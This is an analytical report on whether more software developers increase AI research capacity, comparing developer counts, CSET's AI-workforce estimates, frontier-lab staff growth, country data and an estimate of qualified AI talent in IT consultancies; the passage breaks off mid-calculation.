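# Does growth in the number of software developers increase AI research capacity?

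## How many software developers are there, and how many work on AI?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) do most of their work in software. They write programs that train a model on data and measure what it can do, then change something and run the programs again. The world has tens of millions of software developers, counting anyone who writes software, professionally or as an amateur, and they already have some of the skill this work takes. This is the basis for the claim that more programmers should mean more AI researchers, and therefore faster progress in AI. If that is right, training more programmers speeds up AI, and so do tools that let more people program.

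The claim that more software developers increase AI research capacity, the ability to produce new AI methods at a given rate, depends on a chain of steps. Some developers must learn the additional skills of an AI researcher, a person who looks for new methods of building, training or understanding AI systems. An employer, such as a university, an ordinary company or a frontier lab, must then pay them to do research. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Researchers (L, for labour) contribute to research effort (R), the combined input to research. The other inputs are experimental compute (E), the computing power used to test ideas rather than to train or serve a released model, and the AI systems that researchers use in their work. Research capacity depends on all three inputs. Research effort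 then has to produce progress. One measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency (A), or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability; it doubles when the compute needed halves.

Economists describe links of this kind with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a one per cent change in another causes, with other inputs held fixed. Pass-through is the elasticity of the number of employed AI researchers to the number of software developers. A second elasticity relates research effort to the number of researchers, and it depends on how easily researchers can replace experimental compute (the elasticity of substitution, sigma; below 1, a shortage of either holds research back). The returns to research, r, are the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from one per cent more research effort. For small changes the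 three multiply:

gain in A from 1% more developers ≈ pass-through × elasticity of R to L × r

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 1.5, one per cent more developers would raise algorithmic efficiency by 0.3 per cent. If any of the three values is near zero, the whole effect is too, even if the other two are large.

To estimate how much growth in the number of software developers increases AI research capacity, we need to know how many developers there are and how many people work on AI, but both counts are imprecise.

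### Counting developers

Published estimates of the number of software developers worldwide range from about 21 million to 225 million. The market research firm SlashData puts the total at 48.4 million. *14 software developer trends & insights you need to know* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) presented this as the current number in March 2026, but SlashData's *Global Developer Population* dates it to the third quarter of 2025. SlashData's *State of Cloud Native Development Q1 2026* (2026) uses a newer survey, which the firm ran between December 2025 and January 2026. It reports 19.9 million "cloud native" developers (people who use several of the newer techniques for running software in data centres), or roughly 39 per cent of all developers, which implies a world total of about 51 million.

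SlashData's research director, Kostas Korakitis, explained how the firm estimates the number of developers in the webinar *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025). The analysts start with accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, along with employment statistics from the United States and the European Union. They combine these with a survey that reaches more than 10,000 developers in each round. The survey also shows how developers are distributed across regions, so the firm doesn't have to assume that the rest of the world resembles America or Europe. SlashData doesn't use page views, downloads or internet addresses, because one person with several machines produces many of each.

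Korakitis counts "anyone involved in software development projects in any capacity" as a developer, including people who assemble business applications with visual tools and write little or no code. The number of people using such tools rose from 5 million in 2022 to nearly 9 million in 2025. Of the 47.2 million developers that SlashData estimated for the start of 2025, 36.5 million were professionals and 10.7 million were amateurs. In an earlier edition of the estimate, SlashData (2019) warned of measurement bias from both the regional nature of the base sources and the survey itself.

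GitHub's own number is several times larger. Its annual statistical review, *Octoverse* (2025), reported more than 180 million developers. Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub, raised this to 225 million on its July earnings call, where its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called them users. "Users" is the better word because GitHub is counting accounts. *Octoverse* equates the more than 5 million developers India added in a year with over 14 per cent of all new accounts, which is correct only if each new account counts as one new developer.

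Opening a GitHub account requires no programming. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark looked at what newcomers do on the site in *不写代码的人，正在涌入GitHub* ("People who don't write code are pouring into GitHub", 2026). One popular project is a collection of some 370,000 classical Chinese poems. Another, a guide to living long and cheaply, gathered 27,000 stars (the site's version of a "like") in less than a month. GeekPark concluded that, even allowing for people with several accounts, a great many users do not write code for a living. Many of those who do want to program are just starting. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* points to the popularity of projects that teach people how to make a first contribution. Between autumn 2025 and July 2026 the site gained some 45 million accounts, nearly as many as all the developers in SlashData's world total, but it is implausible that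 the number of programmers doubled in those months. The surge may even inflate SlashData's figure, since the firm uses GitHub accounts as an input and its survey is the only check on whether new accounts raise the estimate.

The low figure of 20.8 million professional developers in 2025 comes from *Data Playground*, an online dashboard by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. JetBrains models the number from labour statistics and its own yearly survey, and a change in its method has raised the estimate considerably. *Unveiling Developer Insights With Our Data Playground* gave 13.4 million professionals for 2023. A year later, *Global Developer Population Reaches 19.6 Million in 2024* (2025) gave the total in its title. JetBrains had brought in new labour data and adjusted for countries where the profession was growing fast. It had also begun to count testers, quality-assurance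 analysts and data scientists, whom the labour statistics had previously grouped with many people who do not code. JetBrains recalculated earlier years on the same basis, which raised the 2023 figure to 18.2 million. The change of method therefore added 4.8 million developers to the 2023 estimate, while growth from 2023 to 2024 on the new basis was 1.4 million.

SlashData's total for 2025 is 26.4 million higher than JetBrains', and the 10.7 million amateurs SlashData includes account for only about 40 per cent of the difference. The other 15.7 million are people whom SlashData treats as professionals and JetBrains does not count. This is probably because JetBrains starts from occupations recognised in labour statistics, whereas SlashData also uses what people say in a survey about their part in software projects, and many people who work on software have other job titles. The gap also appears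 in the regional figures. SlashData finds 9.5 million developers in North America, including amateurs, while JetBrains finds 2.9 million professionals in the United States, and Canada is far too small to account for the difference. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which 极客公园 cites, counted 1.71 million people employed as software developers in 2025, but that is a single occupation that excludes testers and data scientists.

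Counts of professional developers are probably more useful for estimating the supply of possible AI researchers. An AI research job requires much more than having an account or spending an afternoon with a visual tool. People who already program for a living are more likely to be close to qualifying, though some excellent researchers began as amateurs.

The disagreement over growth matters more than the disagreement over size, because pass-through compares rates of change. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of professional developers rose by 67 per cent in SlashData's series, from 21.8 million to 36.5 million, but by 20 per cent in JetBrains' series, from 17.3 million to 20.8 million. If the number of AI researchers grew by 40 per cent over the same period (an invented figure), dividing that rate by the growth rate of developers would give 0.6 with SlashData's series and 2 with JetBrains'.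 The number of AI researchers would appear to have grown more slowly than the number of developers in the first case and twice as fast in the second. Neither ratio would show that growth in developers caused growth in AI researchers.

SlashData's figures also suggest that growth is slowing. The total grew by 15 per cent in the year to early 2023, 21 per cent the next year and 10 per cent the year after. In that last year, the number of amateurs fell by more than a million. The share of developers aged 18 to 24 fell from nearly a third at the start of 2022 to 23 per cent three years later. Korakitis regards amateurs as the traditional source of new professionals and sees their decline as a warning about the long run. GitHub's sign-ups suggest the opposite, so either fewer young people are taking up programming or more of them now do it in ways SlashData's survey misses.

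### Developers who report working on AI

SlashData's survey of early 2026, which asked developers what they work on, found about 7.3 million cloud native developers in machine learning and AI. SlashData counts developers as cloud native if they use at least two technologies from a list, or three if they are backend developers. Among professionals in machine learning and AI, 42 per cent met this definition. If the same rate holds for everyone in the field, some 17 million people take part in machine learning or AI projects, about a third of all developers. As a rough comparison from one country, JetBrains' dashboard estimates that 843,000 of India's 2.85 million professional developers, or 30 per cent, do "AI engineering".

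Both firms' surveys suggest that close to a third of developers have something to do with AI, but that includes work far removed from AI research. A programmer who connects a shop's website to a commercial chatbot could reasonably be counted in either survey without having trained a model or changed how one works. The 7.3 million figure also has a wide margin of error, because estimates for subgroups like this change more than the real workforce could. The estimated number of cloud native developers rose 28 per cent in six months, from 15.6 million to 19.9 million, while the cloud native share of server-side developers, historically the core of the group, fell from 58 to 52 per cent.

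### The CSET count of AI development workers

A much stricter count comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) argue that earlier estimates mixed up three groups: people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in other jobs, and people whose tasks AI may change. They set out to count only the first group. They define an AI development worker as someone whose job requires specialised knowledge and skills and contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. This work includes designing, training, adapting, scaling and deploying models, as well as writing the software around them.

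The data were the full text of US job postings from the labour-market data company Lightcast. Experts labelled 1,023 postings by hand and judged 230 of them to be AI development jobs. For each posting, they answered yes, maybe or no to two questions: whether the role contributed directly to building an AI system, and whether it needed technical AI skills. A posting counted if the answer on contribution was yes, whatever the answer on skills, or if the answer on contribution was maybe and the answer on skills was yes. This rule is a little looser than the written definition, which requires both, so a project manager on an AI product can count without any technical AI skills.

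The labellers went by duties more than titles. A business analyst belongs in the group if the main task is helping a data science team develop an AI product, but not if the job is building dashboards with a general understanding of machine learning. The labellers also excluded one machine learning engineer's posting because the work was mostly on mapping software that used sensor data.

No team could read hundreds of millions of postings this way, so Rathinam and Kinoshita built a classifier. They wrote more than 60 rules of thumb. Some search for key phrases, such as one about building machine learning pipelines, and others prompt a small language model with a question about the posting. Each rule is unreliable alone, so they used a statistical model that compared where the rules agreed and disagreed to give each of 50,000 postings a provisional label. They then used these labels to train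 a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that returns a yes or a no for any new posting.

The team tested the classifier on 108 further hand-labelled postings, 45 of them for AI development jobs. It found 43 of those 45 and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63. Its recall, the share of true AI postings it found, was therefore 95.6 per cent, and its precision, the share of flagged postings that were AI jobs, was 86.0 per cent. The overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.7 per cent. (A table in the brief lists 63 AI postings and 45 others, but the text's figure of 45 AI postings fits the percentages.)

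That is a good score, but the test does not much resemble the real task, because AI jobs made up 42 per cent of the test postings and less than 1 per cent of real ones. If the classifier had wrongly flagged ordinary postings across the whole US market at the test's rate of 7 in 63, it would have labelled more than a tenth of all American vacancies as AI development. It labelled 0.8 per cent in 2025, so its error rate on typical postings must be far lower. This makes sense, because the researchers deliberately added postings that mention AI to the test, and those are harder to sort than an advertisement for a lorry driver. But because AI jobs are so rare, even a very small error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.4 per cent of ordinary postings, about half of everything it flagged in 2025 would be a mistake, and a test with 63 ordinary postings cannot detect a rate that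 low. The true error may well be modest. Reading a few hundred of the postings flagged in 2025 would show how many were mistakes, but the brief reports no such check.

The classifier counted 1.6 million of the 484.6 million postings from January 2010 to February 2026 as AI development, or about 0.3 per cent. About a fifth of these, 331,445, appeared in 2025, when they made up 0.8 per cent of all postings. The share dipped in 2023, when demand for technical staff fell generally, and has risen since 2024. Data scientists, data engineers, software developers and machine learning engineers account for nearly 45 per cent of the AI development postings. Job titles are again a poor guide to which postings involve AI development. The classifier counted 94 per cent of postings for machine learning engineers, but only 66 per cent of those for general AI engineers and 52 per cent of those for data scientists.

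### From job postings to workers

Postings measure hiring. To estimate how many people hold such jobs, Rathinam and Kinoshita took each occupation's share of AI development postings, multiplied it by the number of people employed in that occupation, and added up the results:

AI development workers = sum over occupations of (AI share of postings × people employed)

If an occupation has 10,000 workers and half of its job postings are for AI development, the formula gives 5,000 AI development workers. The total for March 2026 was about 519,000 people, or 0.3 per cent of US employment.

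This method assumes that the share of an occupation's job postings that are for AI work equals the share of its workers who do AI work. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles, and they defend it by citing earlier labour studies that took a similar approach. The assumption is doubtful in a fast-changing field because postings reflect current hiring, while employment includes people hired years ago. Suppose 10 per cent of an occupation's 100,000 workers build AI, but employers have turned towards AI and 30 per cent of new vacancies are for AI work. The formula would give 30,000 AI workers instead of 10,000. Frequent job changes have a similar effect, since a post that falls vacant every year produces more advertisements than one held for a decade.

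Other errors push the estimate down. A company may hire ten engineers through one advertisement, or recruit through personal contacts and advertise nothing. Lightcast builds its worker profiles mainly from online sources, so people with no online presence are missing, though Rathinam and Kinoshita reasonably expect few such people in so technical a field. The brief also does not state which years' postings supplied the shares. If the shares are averages since 2010, they understate today's AI work in any occupation that took it up recently. The estimate of 0.3 per cent of employment matches the long-run share of postings, not the 0.8 per cent share for 2025. This is consistent with the use of long-run averages, but differences in how often occupations advertise could also explain it.

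Managerial roles, such as vice president of engineering, make up a larger share of the brief's employment estimate than of the postings. Rathinam and Kinoshita plan to examine whether this reflects a gap between the existing workforce and the one employers want. The method cannot reveal such a gap within an occupation, because it assumes the share among workers equals the share in postings. Managers may make up a larger share of the employment estimate simply because companies employ many of them for every one they advertise for. A proper test would classify a few hundred worker profiles from one occupation, such as data scientists, by what the people actually do and compare the result with the 52 per cent from postings.

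Until someone does that, 519,000 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even if it is off by a factor of two in either direction, between about 260,000 and 1 million people build AI, which is still a very small part of the American workforce.

### How the AI share depends on definition

Estimates of the AI workforce depend heavily on how it is defined. CSET's earlier method selected whole occupations that had some relation to AI and counted everyone in them. When Rathinam and Kinoshita applied it to the same data, they got 80 million AI job postings since 2010 instead of 1.6 million, and nearly 28 million current workers instead of 519,000. CSET has called both groups of workers the "AI workforce". The larger count is about 54 times the smaller one, equals roughly one American worker in six, and exceeds JetBrains' count of professional developers worldwide.

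The total number of developers is nearly as uncertain. CSET's 519,000 AI development workers equal 30 per cent of the 1.71 million software developers in the US employment statistics, 18 per cent of JetBrains' 2.9 million American professional developers, and about 5 per cent of SlashData's 9.5 million North American developers. None of these is a true share, because the CSET group includes managers and others who are not developers. Still, credible figures can support the claim that AI employs a large part of the programming workforce or the claim that it employs a tiny part.

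Even the strict CSET definition is too broad to measure AI research capacity. Rathinam and Kinoshita do not separate people who look for new methods from people who apply known ones. The occupations at the top of their list, data scientist and data engineer, suggest that most of the half million apply known methods. The people who publish AI research and the staff of the frontier labs are even smaller groups.

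The groups in the table below get narrower within each region, but the narrower groups are not entirely contained in the broader ones. Some members of the CSET groups have never written software, and a professional developer may not have a GitHub account. The figures also differ in date and method. Dividing one row by another therefore gives at best a rough proportion.

| Group | Number | Source and date | Who is in it |
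|---|---|---|---|
| **World** | | | |
| GitHub users | 225 million | Microsoft, July 2026 | Holders of accounts, including beginners and people who do not code; one person may have several |
| Developers in the widest sense | 48.4 million | SlashData, third quarter of 2025 | Professionals, amateurs and users of visual tools |
| Professional developers, broad count | 36.5 million | SlashData, early 2025 | People with any professional part in software projects |
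| Professional developers, by occupation | 20.8 million | JetBrains, 2025 | Coding occupations, with testers and data scientists |
| Cloud native AI developers | 7.3 million | SlashData, early 2026 | Developers on machine learning or AI projects who also use several cloud techniques |
| **United States** | | | |
| AI workforce, older CSET definition | nearly 28 million | Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026 | Everyone in occupations with some relation to AI |
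| Professional developers | 2.9 million | JetBrains, 2024 | Coding occupations, with testers and data scientists |
| Employed software developers | 1.71 million | Bureau of Labor Statistics, cited by 极客公园, 2025 | One official occupation |
| AI development workers | about 519,000 | Rathinam and Kinoshita, March 2026 | People whose jobs contribute directly to building AI systems, some managers included |

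## Has the AI research workforce grown in step with the number of developers?

No, the staff of the frontier labs has grown roughly five to eight times as fast as the world's developer population, and the multiple is higher if more cautious counts of developers are used.

Growth rates this far apart are easier to compare in log points than in percentages. Growth by a factor of f equals 100 × ln f log points. For small changes the two units nearly coincide (a rise of 10 per cent is 9.5 log points), but a doubling is 69 log points and a tripling is 110. Successive changes in log points can also be added, whereas percentages compound. A quantity that doubles and then triples grows by 69 + 110 = 179 log points, which is a sixfold rise.

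### Growth in the number of developers

SlashData estimates that the number of developers rose from just over 31 million at the start of 2022 to 47.2 million at the start of 2025, or 14 log points a year. Growth then slowed, and the estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was 48.4 million, only 2.5 per cent higher than at the start of that year. Growth may have recovered somewhat since. SlashData's newer survey (2026) implies a total of about 51 million, which would put growth over the year to early 2026 at about 8 log points, give or take one for rounding. In the spring of 2025 Korakitis, of SlashData, thought the population might stop growing within a year or two if the slowdown continued at the same rate, but it was apparently still growing in early 2026.

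In JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem*, the number of professional developers grew from 14.1 million in 2019 to 20.8 million in 2025, an increase of 6 or 7 log points a year. The pace was much the same before and after 2022.

American employment data are closer to JetBrains' series than to SlashData's. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, put the number of employed US software developers at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Slashdot's *The Case Against an Imminent Software Developer Apocalypse* quotes ZDNet for the starting figure, just under 2.1 million. The rise is therefore 19 per cent, or a little over 5 log points a year. Bessen's figure is well above the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1.71 million for 2025, probably because it comes from the Bureau's household survey, while the lower figure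 comes from its survey of employers. Other series look weaker than Bessen's, with US employment across all occupations that involve coding still rising since 2022, but much more slowly than before.

Bessen, a professor at Boston University, argues that AI tools have not cut developer jobs because demand for software has grown faster than productivity. Real output per developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. But cheaper and better software brought in more customers, and total output grew by about 9.3 per cent a year, so employers needed more developers. Bessen warns that this may not last. Textile employment grew for over a century as mechanisation made cloth cheaper, then fell once people had all the cloth they wanted.

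If employers hired 400,000 more developers because they had more software to write, those developers are busy writing it. An AI lab that wants to hire one has to outbid an employer who also wants more developers. Growth in the number of people who can program but don't work as developers would be a different kind of supply, and employment figures don't measure it.

Some of the recent demand for developers also comes from AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-advertising site, found that US software postings had grown by almost 15 per cent since late February 2025, while total job postings fell by 7 per cent. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 per cent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and senior roles made up 71 per cent. Employers mostly wanted experienced people, so a recent surge of beginners does little to meet this demand.

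### Growth in frontier-lab staff

There is no established yearly count of the world's AI researchers to compare with these series. CSET (2026) estimated the American AI development workforce at only one date. It also counted job postings over time, and the 2025 total is about four times the yearly average for 2010 to 2024, so the growth extends well beyond a few famous companies. Still, the frontier labs' staff numbers are the best available substitute for estimating the workforce's growth rate.

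Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compiles staff counts from company statements and press reports. These counts imply that staff at the leading independent labs multiplied by roughly two to three each year over 2023–2025. Fitting a constant growth rate to the counts gives a factor of about 1.7 a year for OpenAI and 3 for Anthropic. Estimates from market research firms, which sell their figures and do not publish their methods, imply yearly factors of 2.0 for OpenAI and 2.4 for Anthropic, but only 1.4 for Google DeepMind, an older and larger organisation.

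The same firms estimate that OpenAI had about 7,400 employees in the autumn of 2025, Google DeepMind 6,700 and Anthropic 2,300. These figures are a year old, and at the growth rates above, OpenAI and Anthropic would have at least doubled in size since then. The OpenAI figure is disputed. Epoch AI's counts are lower, and on their trend the company would not reach 7,400 employees until 2027. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has also cautioned against the higher numbers.

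Mixing the two kinds of count exaggerates growth. Press reports put OpenAI at 770 employees in November 2023, and market researchers put it at 7,400 less than two years later. Together, these figures would mean that its workforce grew nearly 3.5-fold a year, faster than either kind of count implies on its own.

A lab's staff also includes people who sell its products, answer its customers and run its offices. Epoch AI tries to count full-time, permanent employees, which excludes part-time data contractors, but it does not separate researchers from other staff. For Google it counts the main AI division, so it may miss the kind of support staff included in OpenAI's total. Companies also differ in what they outsource. When Google merged DeepMind with its other AI group, Google Brain, the division grew without anyone new entering the field.

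The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly than the number of employees, because these labs became large businesses during the same years. Suppose a lab's staff doubles two years in a row while the proportion who are researchers falls from 60 to 40 per cent (invented shares). Its staff quadruples, but its researchers increase only 2.7-fold, or by 49 log points a year compared with 69 for all staff. That is still more than three times the growth rate of SlashData's developer total.

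### How much of the growth more developers could account for

The number of AI researchers always equals the number of developers multiplied by the AI share, the number of researchers per developer:

AI researchers = developers × AI share

growth in AI researchers = growth in developers + growth in AI share (in log points)

This is true by definition, even though some researchers were never software developers. If we use lab staff as a proxy for researchers, their number grew by 69 to 110 log points a year (the left side of the second line), while the number of developers grew by 14. The AI share must therefore have grown by 55 to 96 log points a year, so the number of lab staff per developer grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 each year.

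If the labs' staff had grown at the same rate as the number of developers (a pass-through of 1), it would have grown by 14 log points a year. That is a fifth of the growth of a lab that doubles each year and an eighth of the growth of one that triples. These fractions depend on which count of developers is used, but under every count, growth in developers falls far short of accounting for all of the labs' growth.

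| Count of developers | Growth per year (log points) | Part of a yearly doubling | Part of a yearly tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub accounts, year to 2025 (GitHub) | 22 | 32% | 20% |
| Professionals, 2022–2025 (SlashData) | 17 | 25% | 16% |
| All developers, 2022–2025 (SlashData) | 14 | 20% | 13% |
| Professionals, 2022–2025 (JetBrains) | 6 | 9% | 6% |
| Employed in the US, 2022–2026 (Bessen) | 5 | 8% | 5% |

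Google DeepMind's slower growth changes the proportions most. It grew by a factor of 1.4, or 34 log points. SlashData's estimate of developer growth, 14 log points, would be about two-fifths of that, and JetBrains' estimate, 6 log points, would be less than a fifth.

The share of growth that developers could account for is even smaller when counted in people. A lab that had 1,000 employees in 2023 and doubled every year would have had 4,000 in 2025. If it had grown only as fast as SlashData's developer total, it would have had about 1,330. So 330 of the 3,000 additional employees, or 11 per cent, correspond to growth in the number of developers. The logarithmic split gives 20 per cent because it gives the first few hundred hires, made when the lab was small, the same weight as the much larger number hired later.

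Allowing for a delay between learning to program and joining a lab would not make the claim more plausible. People who joined a lab in 2024 may have started programming in 2019 or earlier, but JetBrains' estimates of the number of developers grew no faster then.

This arithmetic doesn't show what caused the growth in lab staff. More developers could explain all of it only if pass-through were between 5 and 8, meaning that a 1 per cent increase in developers raised lab staff by 5 to 8 per cent. It's hard to think of a mechanism that strong. The arithmetic is equally compatible with a pass-through of zero, in which case the labs would have hired the same people even if the number of developers hadn't grown.

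The leading AI labs employ few people relative to the number of developers, which makes a low value plausible. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had some 16,400 employees in the autumn of 2025, by market researchers' counts, or about one for every 2,200 professional developers in SlashData's estimate. SlashData's count of professional developers grew by as many people as the three labs employ every day or so, and JetBrains' count did so every five days. If any competent programmer could do the work, the labs could have filled every post many times over from the developers who already existed in 2022. A larger population would then matter only if it included more of the rarer people the labs want, or made them cheaper to hire.

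AI may also increase the number of developers. GitHub sign-ups jumped to a higher level when the company released a free version of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, in December 2024, and nearly 80 per cent of new users now try Copilot in their first week. If AI progress attracts both people to programming and money to the labs, the numbers of developers and AI researchers rise together even if neither affects the other.

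The AI share cannot keep rising at this rate. If the three labs kept growing by 55 to 96 log points a year, within 8 to 14 years they would employ as many people as there are professional developers in the world. Their growth will slow long before that. Once the share stops rising, the identity implies that the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the number of developers. The size of the developer population hardly mattered between 2023 and 2025, but it could later limit the number of researchers, unless AI systems have taken over the work by then.

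### Comparing countries

If more developers lead to more AI researchers, countries with many developers should have many researchers. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's yearly statistical review, gives the number of AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, not including China. The data company Zeki identified them by visible output such as papers, datasets and new models. The United States has 220,520, India 50,460 and Germany 48,520.

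GitHub's developer totals are a poor match for the size of the AI research workforce. In 2025 GitHub had 28 million developers in the United States, 21.9 million in India and 6.89 million in Brazil. That makes 7.9 AI authors and inventors per thousand GitHub developers in the United States, 2.3 in India and 1.6 in Brazil. India has since reached 27 million developers, according to IANS's *India’s developer community surges to 27 million on GitHub* (2026). That is close to the 2025 American total, but it doesn't mean India now has nearly as much AI research as the United States.

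Timing explains part of the difference, because a person who opened a GitHub account last year has not had time to become a researcher. In 2020, India had 4.5 million developers on GitHub and the United States had 10.2 million. Dividing the number of researchers in 2025 by the number of developers in 2020 gives 21.6 researchers per thousand developers for the United States and 11.2 for India. This reduces the American advantage from more than threefold to a little under twofold.

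GitHub's country figures also include accounts that people may no longer use, although they exclude bots and spam, according to the *Developers* page that defines them. Counting commits, the sets of changes that programmers save to a project, avoids this problem by measuring activity. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, gives 2025 commit figures for several of the countries in the AI Index. These figures track the number of AI authors and inventors much more closely than the number of accounts does.

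| Country | GitHub commits (millions) | AI authors and inventors | AI authors and inventors per million commits | Share with a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,060 | 220,520 | 208 | 42% |
| India | 446 | 50,460 | 113 | 19% |
| Germany | 253 | 48,520 | 192 | 26% |
| United Kingdom | 183 | 34,370 | 188 | 51% |
| France | 151 | 18,820 | 125 | 41% |
| Netherlands | 95 | 13,960 | 147 | 30% |
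| Spain | 87 | 9,170 | 105 | 39% |

The number of commits varies twelvefold across these seven countries, but the number of AI authors and inventors per million commits varies only twofold. On a log-log plot of AI authors and inventors against commits, the best-fit line has a slope of about 1.15, or 1.06 without the United States. This means that a country with 10 per cent more commits has roughly 11 or 12 per cent more AI authors and inventors.

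This is the best evidence in these data for a close link, but the slope doesn't establish how much growth in developers increases the number of AI researchers. The data cover only seven countries. A rich country with good universities and many technology companies will have more programmers and more AI researchers, so the slope would look the same even if neither group influenced the other. AI researchers also write code, so the total includes their own commits.

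The link almost disappears when research is measured by finished AI systems. Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, chosen because they advanced the state of the art, were historically important or were widely cited. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 institutions in the United States contributed to 50 of them, those in China to 30 and those in South Korea, in third place, to 5. Canada, Hong Kong, France and the United Kingdom had one each, and the French and British models were the only two from Europe. Germany had none, although it has about eight times as many AI authors and inventors as South Korea, which has 5,960.

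Regions differ widely in how many notable AI models they produce per developer. By SlashData's figures, North America has 9.5 million developers and Greater China has 5.8 million, and each had a little over five notable models per million developers. Western Europe has as many developers as North America but had about 0.2 models per million. South Asia's developer population nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, to 7.5 million, but no South Asian country is among the leading producers of notable models.

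Notable models are a narrow measure of AI research. The list is hand-picked, a model with authors in two countries counts for both, and the yearly total fell from 119 in 2023 to 95 in 2025 while the field was clearly growing. A European method used in an American model doesn't count toward Europe's total. Even so, a gap of about 25 to 1 between regions with equal numbers of developers is far too large for selection to explain.

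### Funding, computing power, universities and emigration

Funding fits the timing and geography of growth in AI research better than the number of developers does. Cumulative investment in OpenAI grew about 2.2-fold a year up to 2025, and in Anthropic about 3.5-fold. That is 79 and 125 log points a year, close to the growth of the labs' staff and many times the growth of the developer population. Funding would also explain why so few places produce notable models. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and only one came from a university working alone. Stanford HAI attributes 42 models to three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The number of notable models a country produces depends mostly on whether one of a few very well-funded firms does its research there.

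Computing power fits the pattern about as well, since the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country. But labs spend the same investment on chips and salaries, so we can't separate their effects using the growth figures. The figures also don't prove that money is enough without people, since investors might not have backed the labs if there had been nobody to hire.

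Universities explain where AI researchers are better than they explain where notable models come from. The gap between India and the United States widens with each step towards research training. India has nearly half as many commits, less than a quarter as many AI authors and inventors, and about a tenth as many with a doctorate (about 9,300 against 92,600). But a high share of doctorates doesn't predict notable models. Just over half of Britain's AI authors and inventors have a PhD, the highest share of all 21 countries, yet Britain had one notable model in 2025. In India, where the share is under a fifth, tens of thousands of people without a doctorate have produced AI work that Zeki could identify.

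Emigration makes national comparisons harder to interpret. The AI Index counts people where they work, so a programmer who trains in Bangalore and does research in San Francisco adds to the American figure. India had the largest net outflow of AI authors and inventors in 2025, and its growing developer population might be adding to research in other countries, an effect that its low ratio wouldn't show.

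The data for a stronger test seem to exist. GitHub publishes the number of accounts in each country every quarter, and Zeki's records go back to 2010. A study could compare countries where the number of developers jumped with similar countries where it did not, and test whether the first group had more new AI researchers five years later, after allowing for investment and university places. Because some researchers emigrate, the study would have to count them in the country where they learned to program.

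## How many programmers could do AI research, and how do others learn to?

Few programmers could do AI research without further training. Of the tens of millions of developers, probably only thousands or tens of thousands outside the field could. The range is wide because hardly anyone has tried to count them. The only systematic attempt covers a single industry, IT consulting, and implies that about one in 2,900 employees is qualified.

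### Qualified people in IT consultancies

Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for people in consulting firms who could do technical work on AI safety. They found firms through the business database Crunchbase, the affiliations on AI papers, web searches and personal contacts. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine learning services. These firms had 3,269,000 employees, nearly all of them in 20 giant companies, while 284 of the firms had fewer than 100 each.

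To count as qualified, a person had to be able to train a model such as GPT-2 from scratch, turn a written method into working code, and find out why a training run had gone wrong. The definition also required reading research papers, turning their ideas into plans and reporting results clearly. A good research engineer could meet it without having thought of a new method, so not everyone in the count is an AI researcher in the full sense. The count may also leave out capable people in neighbouring jobs, such as those who keep machine learning systems running.

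Two reviewers labelled 585 LinkedIn CVs by hand and judged 153 of the people qualified. The team tested keyword searches and language models against these labels and kept the best three of each. The keyword searches looked for phrases such as "research scientist" or ruled out CVs with words such as "customer". The language models classified each person as qualified or unqualified based on the whole CV. A statistical model then combined the six classifications, allowing for the fact that language models tend to make the same mistakes. The median estimate was 1,121 qualified people, with an 80 per cent interval from 252 to 3,165.

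The 1,121 qualified people make up 0.034 per cent of the 3,269,000 employees, or 1 in 2,900. The paper's discussion puts the density at about 0.01 per cent, which doesn't follow from its own totals but is close to the figure for the giant firms alone, roughly 1 in 8,000. In the 360 firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, about 1 in 50 employees is qualified. These firms have half of all the qualified people but less than 1 per cent of the workforce. The method detected no qualified people in 126 firms.

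Many employees of a consultancy don't program, so the density among programmers must be higher. If a third of employees program (an invented share), the density among programmers is about 1 in 970.

### Why the estimate depends on prior assumptions

Counting a rare skill with an imperfect test is difficult. In the hand-labelled sample, the combined classifier had a sensitivity of 0.79, meaning that it recognised 79 per cent of the qualified people. Its specificity was 0.926, so it correctly rejected 92.6 per cent of the others. Suppose someone simply applied it to all 3.27 million employees and counted the acceptances, and the true number of qualified people were 1,121:

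wrongly accepted ≈ 3,269,000 × (1 − 0.926) ≈ 242,000

correctly accepted ≈ 1,121 × 0.79 ≈ 890

Only about 1 in 270 of the people accepted would be qualified. CSET's classifier for job postings had the same weakness, though AI jobs are far more common among postings than qualified people are among consultants.

Schons and colleagues therefore gave each firm a prior, an assumption about how common qualified people are before looking at any CVs. The average prior was 10 per cent for firms with fewer than 100 employees, 5 per cent up to 1,000, 1 per cent up to 10,000 and 0.1 per cent above that. Bayes' theorem then updates the prior with the verdict on each CV:

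odds after acceptance = prior odds × (0.79 ÷ 0.074) ≈ prior odds × 10.7

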